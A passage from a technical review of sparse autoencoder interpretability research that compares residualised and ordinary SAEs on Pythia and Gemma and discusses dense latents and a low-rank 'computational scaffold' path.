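| Increase in loss with all chosen layers replaced in one run, Gemma | 1.591–2.371 | 0.743–1.093 | Lower |
| Accuracy of a probe using five features, Gemma | 0.865 | 0.901 | Higher |
| Removal of a misleading cue, Pythia, 160 active features | 0.035 | −0.022 | Higher |

The residualised SAEs explained about 4 percentage points less of the variance in Pythia, but in Gemma they harmed the model's predictions about half as much. This is further evidence that a reconstruction score is a poor guide to how useful a dictionary is, even at a single site. Poduval and colleagues suggest that their SAEs use less capacity on content that the stream merely carries forward.

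The comparison isn't quite even, because an ordinary SAE with 40 active features rebuilds each layer from those 40 alone, while a residualised one rebuilds the fourth layer from its own 40 and the 120 from the three layers before it. The ordinary SAEs did better in Pythia when only 40 active features per layer were available and all four layers were replaced in one run. They were also usually better at removing a misleading cue without harming the useful signal.

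A deeper problem is that residualised SAEs can miss new information that a layer adds if it is predictable from the earlier stream. If the model adds "France" whenever the earlier stream contains "Paris", a linear map can learn the connection and subtract "France" before the second SAE is trained. That SAE would then have no feature for "France", even though the layers in between retrieved it. Residualised SAEs therefore describe what the linear map cannot predict at a layer, which is close to what the layer adds but not the same. Poduval and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful predictor might remove even more of what researchers want to see.

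*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* applies linear maps to the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers to correct a later SAE's errors, rather than subtracting a prediction before training. This reduced the errors more than the paper's other method, a slower search for the best feature strengths.

### Features that are active most of the time

SAEs are built on the assumption that each token needs only a few features, but some of the features they learn are active on a large share of all tokens. Lieberum and colleagues found a cluster of these in *Gemma Scope*'s residual stream SAEs. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) defines a dense feature as one that is active on more than 10% of tokens, and argues that such features reflect something real in the model rather than a fault in training.

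Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, suggest that part of the stream is real but unsuited to a sparse description. They add a small linear path alongside the SAE:

x̂ = U V x + W_dec f + b

V compresses the stream to 24 numbers and U expands them again, with no sparsity penalty on either. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where the stream has 2,304 dimensions, this cut the number of dense features by up to 84%. With the same number of active features, the remaining features also did better in probing tests and in tests of changing one concept without affecting others.

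Deng and colleagues call the part that the linear path absorbs a "computational scaffold". It largely matches the directions along which the stream varies most and the coordinates with unusually large values. Removing it multiplied the model's loss by 7.5, while removing the 24 directions of greatest variance, which are geometrically almost the same, multiplied the loss by only 2.8.

A loss 7.5 times as high is hard to interpret. If the normal loss were 2.5, it would rise to about 19, whereas assigning equal probability to each of Gemma 2's 256,000 tokens would give a loss of about 12.5. Removing the scaffold seems to break the model altogether, so we can't tell from the experiment which computations depend on the scaffold.

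A classifier could identify the topic of exam questions from the residual stream with 98.7% accuracy. Removing 2,048 sparse features related to topic barely changed the accuracy, but removing the scaffold reduced it to chance. A researcher could therefore find many sparse features that seem to represent the topic and delete them all without removing the topic from the stream.
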